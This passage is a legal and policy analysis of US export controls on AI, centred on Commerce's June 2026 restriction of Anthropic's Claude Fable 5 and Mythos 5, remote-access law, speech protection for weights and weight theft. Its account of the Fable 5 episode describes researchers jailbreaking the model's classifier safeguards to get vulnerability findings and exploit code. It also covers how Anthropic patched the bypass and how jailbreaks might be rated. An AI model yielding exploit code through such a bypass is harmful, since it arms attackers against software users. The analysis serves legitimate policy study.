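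Defenders of the rule can point to the time lost in restricting remote access. McQue's (2026) *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* describes how Chinese companies could use advanced American chips over the internet despite the limits on shipping them to China. Authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, of selling such access. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The diffusion rule would have narrowed this gap by limiting chips in third countries and making some buyers promise not to rent them out for training very large models. A company willing to hide its customers might have broken that promise too, so the Megaspeed case does not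 show that the rule would have worked.

The argument for uniform terms has held up better. Miller & Chevalier found that the government increasingly used export controls for general foreign policy, and less for national security alone. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. It suspended the change within two months because of trade negotiations with China. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on exporting some chips to China, and in July it gave the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment. There may have been good reasons for each decision, but a company planning a data center could not have predicted these decisions from a published standard.

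However, a uniform rule is no more durable than a deal if the next administration can abandon it, and BIS abandoned the diffusion rule after four months. The rule would also have sent BIS many more license applications when, according to Miller & Chevalier, the agency was already processing them more slowly. License Exception AIA would have spared companies from the listed countries much of that delay, but Emirati or Indian applicants would have had to wait.

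The January 2026 policy on chips for China also shows that the administration had not given up on security conditions. Under it, the administration expects a Chinese recipient to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorized remote use (Federal Register, 2026). Since the repeal, no general rule has set comparable conditions for an American developer that stores its best model's weights in a foreign data center.

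The administration soon wanted some control over models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The entry for weights was still in the regulations, but BIS had promised not to enforce it, so Commerce sent Anthropic a letter instead. This supports the defenders' view that the government would need a standing policy. It does not show that the January 2025 rule was the right one, because the entry applied only above a training threshold that the two models may not have reached and did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet.

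## What happened when Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The Commerce Department's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a filter against the reported weakness and made promises about future models.

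### Two versions of one model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

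Anthropic intended Fable 5 to give the public all the model's abilities except the dangerous ones. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for an attack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. It warned at launch that some users would probably still find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

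A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before launching them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the scheme's first test. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

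Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

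### The letter of June 12

Officials phoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call, officials gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered reexports, transfers within a foreign country, and deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. It took effect immediately and had no end date. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

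Whether someone is a "foreign person" depends on their legal status in the United States, not on whether their country is friendly to it. Under the letter, a Chinese citizen with American permanent residency could have kept using the models, but a British engineer working for Anthropic on a temporary visa could not.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either provision covers people who use a model over the internet.

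Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night but kept its older models available. Checking citizenship when someone opened an account would not have been enough, because many requests reach Claude through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a sales platform or coding tool can forward questions from employees whom Anthropic never deals with directly. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check their own users' nationality.

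### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

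Anthropic denied this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the same demonstration code.

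These results weaken the government's case, especially its concern about foreign military intelligence. If a Chinese model can already do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, cutting off Chinese users denies them little. But Anthropic was testing its own defense, and it tested only the results in the report. A skilled attacker might have gotten more from the same technique. Commerce published no technical evidence during the dispute, so outsiders could not check whether officials knew of a more serious bypass. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, an independent researcher who had seen the findings said the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

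The bypass also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) gives a possible reason. It reported that officials thought Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the military-intelligence provision better than the bypass does, but it would better justify removing those partners than barring every foreigner.

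### Anthropic's complaint about the process

Anthropic objected that Commerce had acted without a clear, fair process based on technical facts, not that the government had the power to stop a release. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of advanced models and a government power to block dangerous ones. The company also argued that applying Commerce's standard to every developer would practically stop new releases, because every known safeguard has some narrow weakness.

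Administration officials blamed Anthropic's conduct for the breakdown. They told Fox Business that the company had dismissed their first warnings and said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and had never refused to fix anything.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on June 14 to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which were published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had consulted other agencies as the Act requires for emerging technologies, and what it would take to end the restriction.

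At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, do not have to approve an is-informed letter. The decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that evaluating models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce office.

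### Trusted partners first

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. More than 100 American institutions were on the list, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

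Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could check a hundred named organizations. Anyone could open an account to use Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers. The exemption for employees was essential because each approved company would otherwise have had to keep its foreign staff away from the model.

The exemption did not mention Fable 5. Read literally, it let a foreign engineer at Anthropic work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the safer version of the same model and the one that needed fixing.

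### What changed before the withdrawal

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in the Amazon report. The company said the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The new classifier also causes harmless coding and debugging work to be blocked more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker.

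Anthropic also changed how it negotiated. *The Trump Administration Is Lifting Its Export Controls on Anthropic's Mythos* (Lowell, 2026) reports that Amodei stopped attending the meetings and Tom Brown, a cofounder whom officials liked better, took over. The company stopped arguing over whether anyone could prevent all jailbreaks and promised stronger safeguards instead.

Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on June 30 in a letter to Brown. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models. Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and computing power for their research. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

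Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of use, since asking a model to fix flawed code takes little skill. Such a scale would have let both sides argue about the risk more precisely.

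Commerce can restore the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out.

### The letter and the diffusion rule compared

| Question | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exceptions tied to open models | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by name |
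| What needed permission? | Sending or sharing the weights | Any export of the models, which Commerce took to include use over the internet |
| Who could avoid a license? | Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries, if they met security conditions | No foreign person, until the exemption of June 26 |
| What about foreign employees? | Exempt if they were permanent staff of a company from a listed country | Covered, including Anthropic's own |
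| How did companies learn of it? | A published rule with 120 days to comply, and a year for the security conditions | A private letter that took effect immediately |
| What happened? | BIS never enforced it | Both models went offline worldwide |

The diffusion rule would not have addressed the danger Commerce described in June, because the rule did not restrict use of models over the internet and the Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 as customers.

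The letter also required Anthropic to get a license to copy either model to a data center abroad, even one secure enough for the diffusion rule's license exception. Lutnick was concerned about who might use the models, and guards and rate limits could not resolve that concern.

A letter can single out one developer, whereas a threshold applies to every developer whose models need similar amounts of training. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That difference in treatment might be reasonable if Fable 5's safeguards were unusually weak for a model of its abilities, but the similar results from GPT-5.5 make it hard to justify. Anthropic's relationship with the administration was also already bad. Earlier in the year, the government had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused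 to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The diffusion rule classified companies by where they were based, so a British engineer at an American firm in London could have worked on the weights. Lutnick's letter made access depend on the engineer's nationality instead. Mayer Brown found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person in the world because of the risk of diversion to particular countries' intelligence services.

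Commerce took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff, and the exemption covered only Mythos 5. Within days of the letter, Rozenshtein had warned that a control covering employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

The two procedures differed less than they appear to in the table. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. But the rule was public, and companies had months to prepare. Anthropic's customers knew the exact terms of the June letter only because reporters obtained a copy.

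Commerce acted quickly, three days after Fable 5 came out. If the bypass had given every user the abilities of Mythos 5, a rule with a four-month compliance period would have come far too late. That risk supports letting officials stop a release for a few days while they examine the evidence, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the restriction for 18 days without telling Anthropic's customers or Congress what would end it.

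## Is using a model over the internet an export?

Using a model over the internet was probably not an export under the regulations as they stood in June 2026. BIS had told companies since 2014 that a foreign customer who uses a program on an American company's servers has not received an export of that program. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the opposite view in the June letter to Anthropic, and Commerce never published a legal defense of that view. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the letter in court but dropped the case when the models became available again, so no judge ruled on it.

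### What BIS had told cloud companies

BIS sometimes answers a company's question with an advisory opinion, a letter about that company's particular facts, and it issued three on cloud services. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered firms that rent computing power to customers who store data or run set programs on their own data. It concluded that supplying the computing power was a service that the EAR did not cover.

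Nixon Peabody (2011) explained that the cloud company was generally not the exporter of technical data that a customer put on its servers, so most of the responsibility fell on the customer. If an American engineering firm's controlled drawings reached a third party in India through its cloud provider, the government would probably pursue the engineering firm. BIS added in a second opinion, in January 2011, that employing foreign IT staff did not make a cloud provider a deemed exporter of its customers' data.

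The third opinion comes closest to the case of AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) was answering a question about an online store whose customers use a program, with all its features, without ever downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), BIS answered that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to that person. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* used Photoshop to show how odd the problem is, since a foreign user works with the program on an American server exactly as if it were on a hard drive at home. By BIS's reasoning, a customer in Delhi who uses Claude Fable 5 over the internet has not received the model.

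The opinions don't quite settle the matter, because an advisory opinion covers only the facts put to BIS. In 2009, BIS was considering customers who supplied their own data and got back the results of their own calculations. A language model also gives its users information from the developer's side of the connection that they didn't have before.

In 2016, BIS clarified that a "release" has to reveal the technology in an item. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter, BIS wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either. For example, a foreign visitor who walks past a machine tool in a factory has not received its design. A Fable 5 customer sees even less than that visitor, only a question and an answer and never the model's weights, architecture or code.

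The regulations also treat source code and object code differently. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which the computer runs. Releasing source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but releasing object code is not. An American company can therefore let an engineer on a temporary visa use a finished program without a license, even if it would need a license to show that engineer the source code.

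This distinction could matter for the weights themselves. BIS classified weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091, so the object-code exclusion could not apply to them. Now that the entry is gone, a lawyer could argue that a file of numbers that only a machine can use is closer to object code than to technology. The Harvard essay's view that access to weights is probably a release of technology still seems stronger, but BIS no longer has an entry classifying them that way.

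When BIS published the diffusion rule in January 2025, it stated that the rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an API. Read strictly, that statement leaves open whether an older restriction already applied. But BIS discussed at length how foreign rivals might get the abilities of American models, and it did not suggest that ordinary customers abroad might already need licenses.

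### When the answer is the export

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a way around the problem of release. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a model's answer may contain such information. If it does, sending the answer abroad is an export, just as emailing it would be, even though the model stays in the United States. He gave the example of an answer that helps someone develop or use tools for cyberattacks.

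This is the best argument for some control over access, and it seems right for a few answers. If a model gave an engineer in Mumbai unpublished design data for a controlled machine tool, it is hard to see why it should matter that the data came from a model. The published-information exclusion would exempt most answers, such as an explanation of a textbook method of machining metal, because anyone can look up the same information. It would not exempt a newly discovered security flaw or a working exploit for it, which were the government's main worry about Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

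Commerce would not need the model's answer to be on the control list, because the power Lutnick used applies to any item subject to the EAR. The list covers technology used to develop "intrusion software", but BIS exempts work on reporting vulnerabilities and responding to security incidents. That exemption would cover much of what defenders ask a model to do.

The Harvard essay has two replies. The first is that Lutnick put the license requirement on the models, by name, rather than on their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help anyone build. Mayer Brown makes the same objection. The second is that an answer does not exist until somebody asks the question, so a rule against giving foreigners access to the model is a rule against potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release.

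The second reply is less convincing on policy grounds, because a license requirement that starts only after the dangerous answer exists would come too late to prevent anything. Rozenshtein saw that the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. That defense depended on a factual question Rozenshtein raised, whether Anthropic's filters worked. If they reliably blocked dangerous answers, the rest of the service contained little that export law could control. If they failed often, a wider restriction made more sense, though perhaps still not one covering every foreigner and every kind of question.

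### When use can copy the model

Commerce could instead argue that access amounts to a release because customers can distill the model, using its answers to train their own. There was some sign that officials were thinking this way. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that the government feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

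The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, slowly and with difficulty, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat session a release.

The comparison works well for foreign users inside the United States, because the exclusion was written for deemed exports. It helps less with users abroad, since sending controlled object code to another country is still an export. For them, the 2014 opinion provides a better reply. No part of the model crosses the border, and the distiller trains a new model with its own weights. The distiller has copied some of the original's abilities, but the EAR control items and information rather than abilities. Export law would also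 become very broad if a service counted as an export whenever customers could eventually learn to imitate it. It could then cover search engines, for example, because foreigners can work out a good deal about how one ranks pages by using it often enough.

Treating use as a release would also create a problem for Commerce. The EAR do not cover technology that its owner has published, and one way to publish is to sell subscriptions to anyone who wants one. If Fable 5's customers received the technology in the model, Anthropic had been publishing it for three days before Lutnick's letter arrived. According to the Harvard essay, the published-information exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible defense. That defense probably would have failed, because Anthropic's customers never get a copy that they could pass on. For the same reason, though, their use doesn't look like an export. Commerce would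 have had trouble arguing that customers received enough of the model for an export but not enough for publication.

### The two powers behind the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Both let Commerce require a license for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, but neither changes what those words mean. If Anthropic's customers receive no item, a license requirement for exporting the item doesn't affect them.

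Section 4817, the Export Control Reform Act's provision on emerging technologies, lists notifying a single company as an example of an interim control, so Congress expected letters of this kind. An export control expert cited by Reuters said Commerce had never used the power before.

But section 4817 applies to technologies the government has already identified through an interagency process with public comment. That process must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would do much to slow its spread. House members raised this point in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later replied to Congress that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't explain how Lutnick could use a power that Congress tied to that review.

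Hoefer distinguishes two theories of when to control a model. Under the first, the government acts only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough, even if others already have it. Hoefer thinks the second theory has more in its favor than its critics admit, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But the process Congress wrote into section 4817 leans toward the first. Had Commerce used it, the department might have struggled to justify the control, given Anthropic's evidence that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do the same work.

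Section 744.22 avoids that process and requires only a finding of an unacceptable risk of diversion to certain countries' military intelligence services. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave that finding some factual basis. But Lutnick did not explain the risk, and News Times reported that the letter did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

The geographic reach is harder to justify. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. The letter left American users alone, so an intelligence officer in Beijing could still open an account that appears to be in Chicago. This weakens any argument from Commerce that it needed a worldwide control because the officer could evade a China-only one with an account that appears to be in Toronto. The letter also cut off close allies. The UK's AI Security Institute,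 a government body, was testing the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Commerce had at least one power that did not depend on the meaning of "export". The EAR restrict what Americans may do to support foreign military intelligence services, even if no controlled item moves. BIS could have used those provisions to tell Anthropic not to serve such users. Anthropic would then have had to screen for them, which is difficult, but it could have kept serving Canadian programmers and its own British engineers.

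Treasury's sanctions powers also extend to services, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. The Harvard essay finds this route weaker still. Sanctions law has no equivalent of the is-informed letter, and an existing emergency order on technology from foreign adversaries deals with imports.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement but kept the legal interpretation behind it. In his June 26 letter readmitting selected institutions to Mythos 5, he still described their access in terms of exports, reexports and deemed exports, in a passage quoted by Axios. BIS has been more cautious in its published rules. Both its January 2026 policy on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, and its November 2026 rule address remote use through hardware licenses. That approach would be hard to explain if BIS believed it could simply require a license for remote use.

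### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes software, built on Fable 5, that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter would have shut them out even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans. On June 23, 2026, Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. In its complaint, it described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that loses access to the best model falls behind competitors and can't catch up later.

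Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Commerce from enforcing it while the case went on. Legion said the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis of most sanctions) and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

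The last claim faced an obstacle because Congress exempted Commerce's work under the Export Control Reform Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual way to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave, or violated the Constitution. Those claims are harder to win, because showing that the official made a poor decision on thin evidence isn't enough. Legion's strongest argument was therefore the basic one, that Congress let Commerce license exports and nobody had exported anything.

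Legion's suit never got that far because it was dismissed after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, and Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." Commerce can bring the restrictions back, so the next company to lose access will have to file a new suit, and an 18-day order may again end before a court can rule.

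### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress has considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick assumed. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. If it became law and BIS wrote a rule requiring a license, a customer's session could need one whether or not it revealed any technology.

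The bill itself would not restrict any model. BIS would have to decide which models to cover, which countries' users needed a license, and how companies should check who their users are. The June shutdown showed how much depends on those checks. If companies could not reliably tell Chinese users from other foreign users, a rule covering only Chinese users could have the same effect as a ban on all foreigners.

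Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence against the June letter, because members of Congress would have little need to give BIS a power it already had. Rozenshtein draws the same inference from the House vote. The inference is weak on its own, because members sometimes vote to clarify a power they think already exists. Courts are also wary of using a later Congress's views to interpret an earlier Congress's law, and here one chamber passed the bill eight years after Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act.

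The bill is stronger evidence when combined with BIS's own record. The three advisory opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, companies had relied on them for years, and the House acted on the same understanding. Commerce can change its interpretation. The Act's definition of "export" starts with "includes", so Commerce could argue that the listed acts are only examples. But the regulations BIS wrote under the Act are more specific, and Lutnick's letter did not amend them.

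### Code, weights and free speech

Even if Congress gave BIS this power, the First Amendment might limit it. A license requirement for information requires people to get the government's permission before communicating. Lawyers call such rules prior restraints, and American courts are especially suspicious of them. Two programmers challenged export law on First Amendment grounds in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export strong encryption software, including by posting it on the internet.

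Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. BIS let him export the printed chapter containing the code but required a license for the same code in electronic form. In 2000, the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government has more room to regulate code because code also makes computers do things.

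Neither case produced a final ruling against the export rules. The San Francisco court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000 before they did. The Cincinnati court sent Junger's case back to the trial judge to consider the new rules. The two cases do not rule out requiring a license to export code, though people often cite them as having established that code is speech.

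Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that people use source code to explain ideas, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. A programmer can learn a method by reading Bernstein's program. Researchers can study weights with special tools, but nobody learns much from reading a trillion numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that limits on sending weights target what the weights do, such as enabling dangerous abilities, and that courts have repeatedly upheld limits of that kind even for source code.

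Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models themselves should get strong protection as "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and produce more of it, though it admits that the point is contestable. The government would then have to show that any restriction served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary. The June letter would almost certainly have failed that test, since it covered every foreigner in order to keep a model from a few intelligence services. The diffusion rule might have had a chance of passing, because it did not restrict published weights or ordinary use.

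How someone shares weights probably matters more than whether weights are speech in the abstract. Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish. Someone who posts weights online is addressing the public, who can examine the model, criticize it, and build on it. A license requirement would block all of that in advance. An American developer that copies its weights to its own server in Abu Dhabi isn't communicating with anyone and hopes nobody will ever look inside the file. If it licenses a copy to a bank, the contract will probably forbid the bank to share it, and the transaction resembles the sale of a machine. A court could accept a license requirement for those transfers without deciding whether weights are ever speech. BIS drew a similar line in January 2025, when it excluded published weights for practical reasons. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*,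 concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

Ordinary use of a model raises a different speech question, because the customer exchanges readable text with it. Foreign citizens abroad can't rely on the First Amendment themselves, but an American user could claim a right to receive information. The June shutdown did cut off Americans, but Anthropic would probably have been legally responsible for that, because Lutnick's letter allowed it to keep serving them.

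Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from sanctions. Congress added that protection to keep sanctions from stopping trade in books, films and similar works. The Harvard essay treats it as a limit that export regulations lack, and Lutnick was using export law, not sanctions. But section 4817 bars Commerce from using that section to control technology covered by the same protection, so Legion could have raised the argument against one of the letter's two legal grounds. It would still have had to show that a model's answers qualify. Treasury has limited the protection to works that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks.

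Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech, so the government shouldn't wait for courts to decide that question. The Supreme Court described what such protections require in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge, and the government must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film.

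Export licensing for AI has so far worked almost the other way around. The diffusion rule had published standards, but an Emirati company that wanted its own copy of an American model would have had to overcome a presumption of denial. In June 2026, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a license, but six days later members of Congress were still asking what criteria Commerce would use to grant one. Congress would also have to lift the exemption from judicial review, at least for weights that a developer wants to publish. The government would lose some speed and secrecy, since officials would have to show a judge evidence like the Amazon findings, in private if necessary, soon after issuing an order. Commerce could still have taken Fable 5 offline on June 12, but it would have had to defend the decision within days.

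## What can export law do about weights that are stolen, imitated or published?

Export law can do little directly about weights that are stolen, imitated or published. Thieves ignore license requirements, a company that imitates a model never receives its weights, and the export regulations stop covering weights once the developer publishes them. Other laws punish theft after it happens, and the United States has begun to sanction companies linked to it. A license requirement still controls what the owner does with copies, which has some value while the best closed models stay ahead of the published ones.

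### Theft

Anyone who sends a controlled item abroad must get a license, even a thief. In practice, this rule affects only people who would ask permission first, usually because they have a business to lose. A hacker in Shanghai who copies an American developer's weights has already broken other laws, and one more offense is unlikely to be a deterrent. The hacker may not even need a license, since BIS deleted the entry for weights in November 2026.

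Prosecutors can charge people who steal weights under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Weights should qualify as a trade secret if the developer has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Stealing a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner carries up to 10 years in prison. If the thief knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the crime is economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years. Prosecutors can also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it suits outside hackers better than disloyal employees because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that it does not cover people who misuse files they were allowed to open.

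The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, shows how this works with an insider. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

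Federal authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime. His lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and kept the others. The evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding did not apply to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government until the end of 2023, months after the uploads.

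On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was also fined $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing the conviction.

On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with it. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions don't freeze the entities' assets, so they will hurt a company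 that wants American investors much more than one that has Chinese money.

The case is only mildly reassuring for a developer worried about its weights. Ding was in California, where police could arrest him. A prison sentence probably deters some employees, but it would do much less to deter an intelligence officer who never leaves China. The case also took more than two and a half years from the last download to the sentence. By then, better training methods would probably have let a rival match a December 2023 model with a small fraction of the original computation.

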